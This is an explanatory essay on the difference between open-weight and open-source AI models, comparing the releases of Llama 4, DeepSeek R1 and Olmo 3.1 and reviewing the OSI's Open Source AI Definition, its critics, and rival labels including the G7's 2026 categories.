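# Open-weight and open-source AI: what the terms mean, who uses them and why weights matter for safety

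## What can be released with an AI model

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. Examples include Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Developers and journalists often call such models "open source". Programmers coined that term in the late 1990s for software whose source code anyone may study, change and pass on (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). But many open-weight models come without the text or programs used to train them, and some have a licence that forbids certain uses.

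What a developer releases matters for AI safety because each part lets people do different things. Someone who has the weights can run the model on a private machine and retrain it for purposes its developer never intended. Checking what went into the model takes much more than the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, so outsiders can do none of this and can only send in questions and get back answers.

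### Training, fine-tuning and running

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It does this with a vast amount of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. Model names often include the number of weights, so a "32B" model has 32 billion. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk.

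Training sets the weights. A training program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it on a smaller amount of more carefully chosen material, a stage called post-training.

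*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a 32B model. The developers pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and added another 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents. They then post-trained it on example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally problems on which the model earned a reward for a good result. The base model took about 47 days to train, and post-training took about nine. Post-training matters more than its length suggests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

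Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of adding text from a language or culture that the original training missed. Fine-tuning requires the weights, the new examples and a training program, but not the developer's own program or the original training data. The set of new examples can also be small compared with the original data. According to the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that checks AI releases part by part, DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported about 1.5 million examples for post-training. Even if each example were 5,000 tokens long, the post-training set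 would hold roughly one two-thousandth as much text as the pretraining set.

Running a model doesn't change its weights. The deployment code loads them, turns the user's words into tokens, does the arithmetic and turns the result back into words. This code can be short because free software now handles most of these steps. The sample program on the page for Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* has seven working lines and relies on Transformers, a free library from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts the weights of many models.

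Running a model requires its weights and deployment code. Fine-tuning it requires the weights, a training program and some new examples. Repeating the original training requires the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. The weights don't help with this, because they are what the training produces.

### The parts of a release

A developer can publish each of these parts or hold it back. "The weights" can mean those of the base model, those of the finished assistant, or those of checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Meta published both base and finished weights for Llama 4. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a close rival of Olmo, has no published base model, so researchers can study only the finished product. A developer may also publish one model and keep a larger one that helped to make it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*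 (2025) announced two downloadable models and described a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion weights. Meta had used Behemoth to teach one of the other two, and did not release it at the time.

A developer who announces "the code" may mean deployment code or training code. Deployment code only runs the finished model. Training code covers everything before that, including the programs that clean the raw text, remove duplicates and adjust the weights.

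Training data is the part that developers most often describe instead of releasing. The description can be a sentence about the kinds of sources or a long data sheet explaining how the developer collected and filtered the material, but neither lets anyone search the text itself. Ai2 publishes the tokens it used to train Olmo's base models, along with the larger pool it picked them from. The pool for pretraining contains nine trillion tokens.

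Documentation includes technical reports and model cards, which are short statements of what a model is for, how its developer built it and how it performed in tests. Developers of closed models can publish these too, as NTIA notes, so documentation does not make a model open.

The last part is the licence, the legal permission to use the rest. Some developers use standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Others write their own licences and add restrictions. The G7 governments now use a separate label, "weights available", for downloadable weights released on such terms. NTIA observes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce, and a licence does little to restrain people who don't care about being sued.

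### Using a service and downloading the weights

Most people who use AI never handle any of these parts. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can see what goes in and out, refuse requests, change the model or cut a customer off. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model remotely. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the new weights.

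Someone who downloads a model chooses the machine it runs on, which may be rented, and decides who sees the conversations. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells Llama users that it cannot view their inputs or outputs unless they send or publish them. That gives a hospital or a bank a strong reason to prefer a download, but it also means that Meta cannot notice when someone uses the model to do harm.

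A developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B on its download page and points people to a later version, but this does not affect existing copies. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), users must delete the model if Meta ends their licence, but Meta has no technical means of making them do so. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to one another. NTIA cites this as a method designed to avoid control by any single party.

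The same model can be available through both kinds of access. DeepSeek released R1 as a free download and on the same day sold access to it through an API, at $2.19 per million output tokens. Amazon, Microsoft and many other companies run Llama for their customers. These customers are in much the same position as users of a closed model, except that they could switch to running Llama themselves. A developer can also choose an option between open and closed, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing the parts in stages and watching for problems between releases.

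### Four models compared

The first column shows the general pattern NTIA describes for closed models, though individual developers vary in how much they document. Each of the other three columns describes a particular model.

| Part | Closed model | Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Olmo 3.1 32B (Ai2, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, after the user accepts the licence | Yes | Yes, with some checkpoints |
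| Deployment code | No | Yes | Announced, but none in R1's own repository | Yes |
| Training code | No | No, apart from fine-tuning examples | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | No; a general description | No; a general description | Yes |
| Documentation | Varies | Launch post and model card | Technical report, later a peer-reviewed paper | Technical report, model card, data sheets |
| Licence | Terms of the service only | Meta's own, with restrictions | MIT | Apache 2.0 |

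Llama 4 comes with the most conditions. Hugging Face gives access to the weights only after the user accepts Meta's terms, which Meta calls "a bespoke commercial license". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse. Everyone else who builds the model into a product must display the words "Built with Llama". Nobody may use it to operate critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Both Llama 4 models handle images as well as text, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to such models from companies based in the European Union and individuals who live there. They may still use products that others have built with the models.

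It is somewhat unclear what code comes with Llama 4. Meta's licence defines Llama 4 to include "training-enabling code", but according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, Meta's repository has only code for running the model. I trust the entry more, because the licence can define Llama 4 to include code that Meta hasn't published.

Meta reports that the training data contains more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video. It lists the sources as publicly available material, licensed material, public posts on Instagram and Facebook, and people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an academic effort to score how much AI companies disclose, gives Meta a point for this answer, although nobody could use it to find out whether a particular book or website was included.

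R1 has far looser terms. DeepSeek (2025) invited everyone to "distill & commercialize freely". Distilling means using one model's outputs to train another. The announcement put "code and models" under the MIT licence, but the index's reviewers found no code in R1's repository. People can still run the model with independent programs such as Ollama. The missing data is harder to replace. The reviewers found no description of the pretraining text beyond its size and its languages, Chinese and English. DeepSeek later added details about the kinds of data in response to peer reviewers at the journal *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

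Outsiders can get nearly every part of Olmo. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists its weights, data and training code as published and well documented. There are small gaps. For example, because of a technical fault, Ai2 could publish only the last few checkpoints from the final training stage of the 3.1 Instruct model. The 3.1 Think version also performed well in the developers' own tests, coming close to Qwen 3 32B and beating it on some mathematics problems. Ai2 (2026) has since released Olmo Hybrid, a smaller model with 7 billion weights that is just as open.

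Meta, DeepSeek and Ai2 all use the term "open source" for their models. Meta offered Llama 4 for download "in keeping with our commitment to open source", DeepSeek called R1 a "fully open-source model", and Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on its *Latest research* page as a way "to lead open-source AI". Yet a large European company may not build on Llama 4, may do almost anything with R1 but cannot see its training data, and could retrain Olmo from scratch with enough chips. Explainers can add to the confusion. Young introduces Meta's first LLaMA as "open-source" and DeepSeek as a source of "open weight" models, although DeepSeek's terms are more generous. Whether any of these developers uses the label correctly depends on what "open source" requires of an AI model. The Open Source Initiative published a formal definition in October 2024.

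## What "open source" requires and whether weights count as source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998. It adapted the definition from guidelines that Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, used to decide which programs to include. In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI. People still disagree about it, mainly because open source software has to come with its source code, and it isn't obvious what counts as the source of an AI model.

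### What the definition requires of software

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria, most of which concern the licence. Anyone must be free to sell the software, give it away, change it and pass on the changed version. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use, so a developer can't forbid harmful uses and still call the software open source. Some researchers have written "Responsible AI" licences that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for people's right to control the software they use, also rejects these licences, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

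Llama 4's licence alone disqualifies it as open source, because Meta restricts who may use the model and for what. Pamela Chestek, an OSI board member, told a conference audience in 2024 that when a system has a commercial limitation, "we don't even need to get into the weeds" about its data (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Models such as DeepSeek's R1 are harder to classify, because its MIT licence lets people do almost anything with it.

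The criterion that matters for those models is the one on source code. Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which people can barely read. Open source software must come with its source code, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) describes as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code doesn't count, and neither does the output of a translator. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (OSI, 2006) explains that people can't improve a program without modifying it, so modifying it should be easy.

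With ordinary software, programmers edit the same text that goes into the compiler. Training data and training code produce an AI model's weights, but someone who wants to change the model usually starts from the weights.

### What the definition requires of AI

The OSI consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), and published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. Under the OSAID, people must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To do this they need the preferred form for making modifications, and the Open Source Initiative lists what that includes:

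- the parameters, which are mainly the weights
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the programs that filtered the data
- "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

This requirement applies even when a developer releases only part of a system. Anyone who calls a set of weights "open source weights" must also publish the code and data information behind them.

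Under the definition, developers can provide data information instead of the training data itself. They must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list any data that other people can download or buy, and say where to get it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and requires developers to share openly licensed data. For data that is public but not openly licensed, or that is on sale, they need only give full details of where to obtain it, and for data such as medical records they need only describe it in detail. But the definition itself does not require developers to release any data.

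The Open Source Initiative (OSI) doesn't require developers to release all their training data, mostly for legal reasons. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted material but not to pass on copies. The OSI also argues that if open source AI could use only open data, it would be limited to a tiny niche, while developers of closed models could use everything else as well.

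Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI doesn't regard these results as certificates and doesn't plan to review individual models. R1 would also fail, despite its licence, because DeepSeek published neither the training code nor a proper description of the pretraining text.

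The terms of release must also be "OSI-approved". Mitchell, a lawyer, points out in *Open Source When We Say So* that the software definition has no such rule. Mitchell imagines a developer who releases the weights, code and data under a new licence that lets anyone do anything. That package still wouldn't be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence.

### Are weights a compiled program or source code?

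The OSI's list is a compromise between two simpler answers. One answer is that weights are like a compiled program:

1. Open source requires a program's source, and a compiled program is not source.
2. A compiler turns source code into a compiled program. In the same way, training code turns training data into weights.
3. So the weights are the compiled program, and the data and training code are the source.
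4. So a developer who releases only the weights has not released open source AI, whatever the licence.

A contributor to an OSI forum thread, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, supports this with a thought experiment. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, a free database program, disappeared, anyone with the source code could compile it again, but if every copy of Llama's weights disappeared, only someone with Meta's data and code could rebuild them.

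I don't think the high cost of training alone rules out comparing it to compiling, though that is the usual objection. Training the base model of Olmo 3 took weeks, while a laptop can compile many programs in minutes. But a programmer who spent $100,000 compiling a program still could not withhold the source code and call the result open source.

Step 3 is the weak point of the argument. The OSI defines source by how people modify a program, regardless of what produced it. The PostgreSQL example shows that outsiders can't rebuild Llama, but the software definition has never required that anyone be able to rebuild a program exactly. To complete the argument, its supporters need to show that people who want to change a model would rather start from the data.

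The other answer is that they would not, and that the weights are therefore the source:

1. Source is the form that people prefer to start from when they make changes.
2. People who change a model, including its own developer, usually start from the weights and fine-tune them.
3. So the weights are the source, as long as suitable code for running and fine-tuning them is available.
4. So weights under an open source licence are open source.

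People often make new models by modifying existing ones. In its slides on the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the OSPO Alliance (2025) records the criticism that nobody needs the training code to make a new version of a model, since people have made thousands of versions of Llama without it. AI developers also start from existing models, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 by training a base model further.

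But people who have only the weights have little else to start from, so their habits are weak evidence of what they would choose if they also had the data. Developers, who have both, fine-tune for small changes and may alter the data and train again for a new generation of models. The OSI wants everyone to have "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers", where to fork means to start a separate version, but someone with only the weights can do just part of what the developer can.

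A contributor to another OSI thread, *Training data access*, rejects the comparison with compiled programs because a model's calculations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But a compiled program's instructions are also exactly defined, even when nobody has the source code. The better reason to doubt the comparison is that weights are much easier to change usefully than compiled code.

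### Removing a topic from a model

Suppose a company wants a customer assistant that has no information about competitors' products. If the company has the model's weights, it can fairly cheaply write example conversations in which the assistant declines to discuss those products and fine-tune the model on them. But this would probably train the model to avoid the subject without removing the information, and a persistent customer might still get it to discuss the products.

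If the company also has the training data and code, it can delete every passage that mentions those products and train the model again. It would then have much better reason to think that the model had never learned about them. Retraining would take a great deal of computing power, however, and the filter could miss passages that describe a product without naming it. The new model would also differ from the old one in other ways, because training involves some randomness, so one could reasonably call it a new model instead of a modified one.

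So the preferred starting point depends on the change. A developer would start from the weights to make an assistant that doesn't talk about competitors, but from the data and training code to make one that never learned about them. Neither simple answer accounts for this, and I think it is the best argument for a list like the OSI's, which includes both. Most changes people make are closer to the first kind, though, so the case for calling weights the source is stronger than critics of "open source" models tend to admit.

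Data information would let the company retrain on the data it could obtain. It would have to leave out all of the private data, because it couldn't search that data for mentions of its competitors.

### Weights under the Apache licence

In a second test case, a developer releases weights and deployment code under Apache 2.0 and publishes nothing else. The licence is open source, but a licence only gives people rights over what they receive and doesn't oblige the owner to release anything more. A software company can release a compiled program under Apache 2.0 and keep the source code private, but the program would not be open source.

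Weights released under an approved licence without the training code and data are open source if weights count as source, but not if they are like a compiled program. The Open Source Initiative calls such parameters "open weights" and treats them as falling short of open source AI because the code and data are missing. The G7 governments also give such releases their own category.

The law has not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, so it is also unclear what the licence covers. If nobody can, people may not need the developer's permission to use them. The OSI takes no position on this and asks only for an explicit assurance that the parameters are freely available to all.

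Debian nearly voted on a proposal to keep models out of its main archive if their developers withheld the training data or program, even if the licence was free. Mo Zhou proposed this *General Resolution* (2025) in April with eight supporters. It called releasing such models under MIT or Apache 2.0 "a generous act", but said they did not meet Debian's standard for free software. Zhou withdrew the proposal within three weeks. Hartman also withdrew a competing option, and apologised in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that "we as a community were not ready for this".

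### Critics who find the OSAID too lax or too strict

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) calls the OSAID "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that training data is the source code of a neural network and that the OSI allows developers to keep both data and "mechanisms" secret. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that developers must release the weights, all the code and all the data they can legally share.

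Maffulli is right about the mechanisms, because the OSAID requires the complete training code. Schneier has the stronger argument about the data, since the duty to share data that Maffulli described is in the OSI's answers to questions but not in the definition. Schneier accepts that some medical data must stay private and suggests calling models trained on it "open weights". That label would group a hospital that publishes everything except its patients' records with a company that publishes only weights, which seems unhelpful.

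In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) also objects that the public can't reproduce systems that meet the definition, but is less sure of the remedy. Kühn thinks all training data would ideally be public and freely licensed, but finds the relation between data and weights "philosophically much more complicated" than that between source code and a compiled program. Kühn says it might take a decade to work out where to draw the line, so the OSI should have published recommendations instead of a definition. The Free Software Foundation has gone further. Kooyman presented its position at the FOSDEM conference, arguing that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch.

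Others think the OSI asks for too much. In Gall (2024), *The Open Source AI Definition*, OSI chair Tracy Hinds acknowledged that some people consider a model's weights and architecture (the layout of its calculations) enough to study and modify it. Hinds called that approach legitimate but not the best basis for collaboration. According to the OSPO Alliance's slides, none of the leading commercial releases met the definition. Meta rejected the definition within a day, telling reporters that "there is no single open source AI definition" (Axios, *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI*, 2024).

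Both groups of critics care whether rebuilding a model is practical. Thierry Carrez, the OSI's vice chair, argued that it is not a practical goal if only a few companies and governments can afford it. A reader of Brockmeier's report replied that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that small models are the most useful for learning how models work. Both points seem right to me, but Carrez's applies only to models that are too expensive for most people to rebuild.

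The OSI also exaggerates the case against weights when it writes that, without data and training code, outsiders can contribute only "superficial fine-tuning". R1 is a counterexample, since DeepSeek made it one of the best reasoning models of its time by training a base model further. Outsiders with a good base model can attempt the same kind of work if they can pay for it.

Amanda Brock, who chairs OpenUK, doubts that anyone should define open source AI. Speaking personally, Brock told Gall that AI is a shifting market made up of software, data and other parts, and that nobody needed a definition of "open source cloud" either. Brock would define the parts separately. This suits a model like R1, because one can say that the weights are under the MIT licence and the training data is private. It doesn't help a lawmaker who wants to give open source AI special treatment, which is partly why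 the OSI wrote a definition.

The OSAID does have supporters. The Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations* includes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Audrey Tang of Taiwan's government.

### Whether common usage settles the question

One could also argue that none of this matters, because words mean what people use them to mean. People commonly call a model "open source" if they can download it, and "closed" if they can use it only through a company's service. The phrase doesn't always refer to source code anyway. In intelligence work, "open-source" information is information that anyone can obtain. On this view, the OSI can recommend another meaning, but it is too late to call the common one a mistake.

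The OSI can't enforce another meaning in any case because, as Kühn notes, it never secured a trademark on "open source". Mitchell expects "open source AI" to remain a vague and profitable marketing phrase.

Being able to download a program doesn't make it open source. People have long downloaded free programs without source code, and they don't call those programs open source. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI was the first to apply the phrase to a large language model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and that it released the training code and data along with the weights. The looser use, for any model whose weights can be downloaded, seems to have spread mainly after Meta released Llama 2 in 2023.

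Usage is also less settled than the argument requires. Young's explainer from July 2026 distinguishes open-source from open-weight models, though it sorts some models oddly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also prefers "open weights", though it compares releasing them to publishing a program's "raw code", which is the comparison in dispute. Since "open weights" is already widely used, there is less reason to accept the ambiguity of "open source".

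The label can also give a developer benefits it hasn't earned. The EU's AI Act exempts some open source AI from certain duties, and the OSI argues that the reasons for these exemptions assume that people can use the models freely. Calling a model "open source" also makes people think well of the company. If the term covers Llama 4, R1 and Olmo, readers can't tell from it which developer has let outsiders see the training data. Given how people use the term, readers should not assume that an "open source" model's data or training code is available.

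### What users of open models think

Lee and colleagues studied how people who run these models understand openness. They collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. After removing deleted and trivial material, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments.

There was too much to read closely, so they used software to group the posts into 56 topics and chose 23 relevant to their questions. From these they took heavily discussed posts, excluding those about closed models or particular hardware. One researcher then read the sample, coded it by theme and discussed the results with the others. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, but as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

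The researchers describe some members as "open source purists", but these purists disagree with each other. Some want everything needed to rebuild the model, including the data and code. Others start from traditional software licences and point out that an open source program need not come with open icons or images, so long as users can supply their own. They regard weights as the same kind of thing, so for them the deployment code alone can make an AI system open source. I find this third view of what weights are the least convincing, because a language model can't do anything without its weights, while a game without its pictures is still recognisably a program.

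The other main group, the "pragmatists", judge a release by what they can do with it. One called a language model's source "economically useless" because hardly anyone can afford to retrain the model. Others said that the commercial limits in restrictive licences are far above anything they expect to earn. Some credited Meta with keeping to the "spirit" of open source.

Members had also built on weights together. One shared a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, and others then donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. This kind of collaboration is one of the main things people value in open source software, and the members did it without the developer's full training pipeline.

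The study can't show which view is most common, because the researchers did not count how many members held each one and chose busy discussions, where strong opinions are probably overrepresented. The posts also end in the month that DeepSeek released R1. But many members knew which data, code and licence rights were missing from the models they used, and debated these omissions in detail. When these users called a model "open source", it was not simply a misunderstanding.

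Lee and colleagues conclude that openness is more a matter of what people can realistically do with a model than a yes-or-no property. The OSI, by contrast, insists that open source is a threshold that a release either meets or doesn't. These positions are compatible if people reserve "open source" for releases that meet the threshold and use other terms for the many useful models that don't.

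## What "open-weight", "weights available" and "source-available" mean

People use "open" to describe both which parts of a model the developer has released and what the licence lets others do with them. R1 has a permissive licence, but its developer published few of its parts. The research collaboration BigScience published the weights, training data and code of its language model BLOOM, but the licence forbids some uses.

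| | Licence allows any use | Licence restricts use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without training data | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 |
| Weights with training data and code | Olmo 3.1 | BLOOM |

A company that wants to sell a product built on a model needs to know which column the model is in, while a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on a test's answers cares more about the row.

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) call a release "complete" if it includes all the parts, and "open" if the parts have permissive licences. Without separate words, they point out, a developer who calls a model "open" might mean that it has an open licence, that anyone can download it, that it comes with extras such as data, or that the parts are thorough enough to be useful. Their "open" is narrower than most people's, because most people would think a model less open if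 its developer hid the training data, whatever the licence.

### Source-available software and its counterpart

Restrictive licences were an issue in software long before they were in AI. Anyone can read the source code of "source-available" software, but its licence restricts what they may do with it. A company might publish the code of its database but forbid rivals to sell the database as an online service. Customers can still check the code for security holes, but the program isn't open source, because the Open Source Definition rules out such limits. White and colleagues think that most "openwashed" projects, which their owners present as more open than they are, are really source-available.

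The counterpart of "source-available" for AI models is "weights available", the G7's label for models such as Llama 4, which people can download but use only within limits. White and colleagues instead apply "source-available" to models, and give BLOOM as an example. That term works for BLOOM but would be misleading for Llama 4, whose source is available only if weights count as source. "Weights available" avoids the dispute over whether they do.

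### Naming proposals in 2023 and 2024

Developers were publishing weights before "open weights" became a common name for the practice, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The phrase was in use by 8 June 2023, when the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker announced a project with Joseph Jacks, founder of the investment firm OSS Capital, to define it. Less than three weeks later, Sijbrandij (2023) wrote in *AI weights are not open "source"* that "Open Weights" was "already gaining traction". Others may have used the phrase before Meeker and Jacks, or it may have spread in those few weeks. The Open Source Initiative says the concept is older, but the earliest work it names is Meeker's definition.

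*Toward an Open Weights Definition* (Meeker, 2023) aims mainly to set a standard quickly, because developers and users were already having to choose between models without one. Meeker and Jacks left out privacy, ethics and rights in the training data, which they expected to take much longer to settle. But they kept the open source principle that a licence may not discriminate between people or uses, so a model with Llama 4's licence would not qualify. Meeker thought the hardest part would be deciding what a developer must disclose as well as what the licence must allow.

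The project's introduction, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, says its founders wanted a new standard because people can read and correct source code but can't tell what weights mean by looking at them. This is a good reason to treat weights differently from code, but the introduction goes too far when it suggests that modifying weights may be "functionally impossible", since people were already fine-tuning downloaded models at the time. The founders also warned against leaving the definition to governments, which they thought had produced nothing consistent or useful in two years.

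They also wrote a licence that lets people do anything with the weights that intellectual property law would otherwise forbid, as long as they tell recipients about the licence. The copy in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0* still has "URL TBD" where the licence's web address should be.

Sijbrandij, a software entrepreneur, worked with Meeker's input on a broader scheme with five kinds of licence:

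- proprietary: nobody may use the material without the owner's explicit permission
- collaborator: approved groups may use it non-commercially, under a non-disclosure agreement
- available: anyone may download it, but not for commercial use
- ethical: commercial use is allowed, but some behaviour or fields of use are not
- open: the licence meets the Open Source Initiative's ten criteria

Each label gives the kind of licence and then the part it covers, as in "Ethical Weights" or "Open Weights". A developer could therefore announce open weights and proprietary data. The categories don't fit Llama 4 neatly, however. Meta's ban on harmful uses makes the weights "ethical", but its limit on very large companies has no obvious connection to ethics.

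In *PALE Large Language Models, instead of "Open Source"* (2024), the computer scientist Fernando Castor proposed dropping "open" and calling these models "Publicly Available, Locally Executable", or PALE. Castor objected to "open source" because developers often keep the training data secret, so users can't anticipate where a model will do badly. Even with the data, Castor argued, users would have only a mass of numbers that is arguably harder to understand than a compiled program. Castor admitted that PALE leaves out people's freedom to use and modify the models. The name describes the models accurately but doesn't indicate the licence, and none of the later definitions adopted it.

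### The Model Openness Framework

White and colleagues turned their distinction into a grading scheme. Several of them work at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects. The scheme lists 17 components of a release and has three classes, based on which components the developer releases. Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and checkpoints.

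The classes measure how much a developer has released, while the licence is pass or fail. A model with restrictions on its weights doesn't qualify even for Class III, so BLOOM has no class despite its published data. Training data is an exception, since a developer can release it under any licence or none and still qualify for Class I.

Neither this scheme nor the Open Source AI Definition treats openness as a spectrum, although *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both that way. White and colleagues warn readers not to take their classes for degrees of openness, and the Open Source Initiative insists on a threshold.

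White and colleagues also think developers have been using the wrong licences for weights, because the MIT and Apache licences cover software and weights are data. They recommend an open data licence for the weights and a software licence for the code that defines the architecture. They worry that a developer whose software licence didn't properly cover the weights could demand royalties once many people depended on the model, though they say nobody has tested this in court. Work on the framework later led to OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights License), a single licence for all the parts, according to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*.

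### The Open Weight Definition

In January 2025 the Open Source Alliance, a group that Sam Johnston convenes, published a draft Open Weight Definition. It is separate from Meeker and Jacks's project, which has nearly the same name. The Alliance presented the draft at the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month. Its press release, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025), offers the label to companies that are "not yet willing or able" to provide training data.

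The drafters changed as little of the Open Source Definition as they could. Belshaw's *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?* reproduces the ten criteria. Developers must supply the weights in the form that practitioners use, so a half-trained checkpoint doesn't count. They must also clearly mark any compressed version. The licence rules are much the same as for software, so R1's MIT licence qualifies and Llama 4's doesn't.

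OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* instructs developers to say "Open Weight" instead of "Open Source" when the training data is missing or lacks a suitable licence. It therefore treats training data as part of a model's source, which is disputed. Johnston says in Bridgwater (2025), *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, that "for AI, the data is the source".

Bridgwater reports that the definition protects people's freedom to use and share a model, but not necessarily to study or modify it. This appears to conflict with the criterion that the licence must allow modified versions. The explanation seems to be that without the training data, people can make only some of the changes the licence permits.

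Some people think even "open weights" is too flattering. A reader of Schneier's post compared it to calling proprietary software "open bytecode" (bytecode is a form of compiled program) and said that a model people can't train themselves is "just freeware". That is a fair complaint about models with no published data, but calling R1 "freeware" would obscure the fact that its users are allowed to modify and resell it, which users of free proprietary programs rarely are.

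### The G7's four categories

On 29 May 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers met in Paris and approved the *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which lists four categories of open AI from most to least open. In all four, the developer releases the AI free of charge.

| G7 category | What the developer releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, deployment code, training code and full training data | Open source |
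| Open Source AI | Weights, deployment code and training code, with training data except where sharing it is legally or technically impossible; information about the missing data takes its place | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and deployment code | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and deployment code | Restricts use, for example by purpose, place or commercial activity |

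The ministers define an open source licence as one that lets people use, inspect, modify and pass on the material without restrictions. They refer readers to the lists of licences that the Open Source Initiative and the GNU project publish.

The text is a "non-binding reference" and does not change national or international rules. The ministers encourage developers, officials and others to use the categories, but a company that calls Llama 4 "open source" breaks no G7 rule. They also ask anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply. This request may be more useful than the categories because it calls for both pieces of information.

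The Open Source Initiative's praise for the text is not independent, because the organisation had a large part in it. Its own account, *Open Source Initiative Helps G7 Deliver Vision On AI Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026), describes a three-month partnership in which its staff helped with the drafting and joined the negotiations, online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented a summary to the ministers, who thanked the organisation in their declaration.

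The ministers' category differs from the organisation's definition, however. The Open Source AI Definition lets developers describe their training data instead of releasing it, while the G7 category allows this only for data they can't share. The G7 wording is a little muddled, as it also describes Open Source AI as including "possibly full training data". The analyst firm RedMonk takes this to mean that developers can choose whether to include the data. The Open Source Initiative's stricter reading fits the rest of the passage better, since an exception for data that can't be shared would be pointless if developers could always leave the data out.

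The G7 glossary is also unclear about whether developers must fully describe data they withhold. It says the information "must should include" a complete description of all the data, which looks like two drafts of the same sentence. The difference would matter if a government put the definition into law.

### How current models fit the categories

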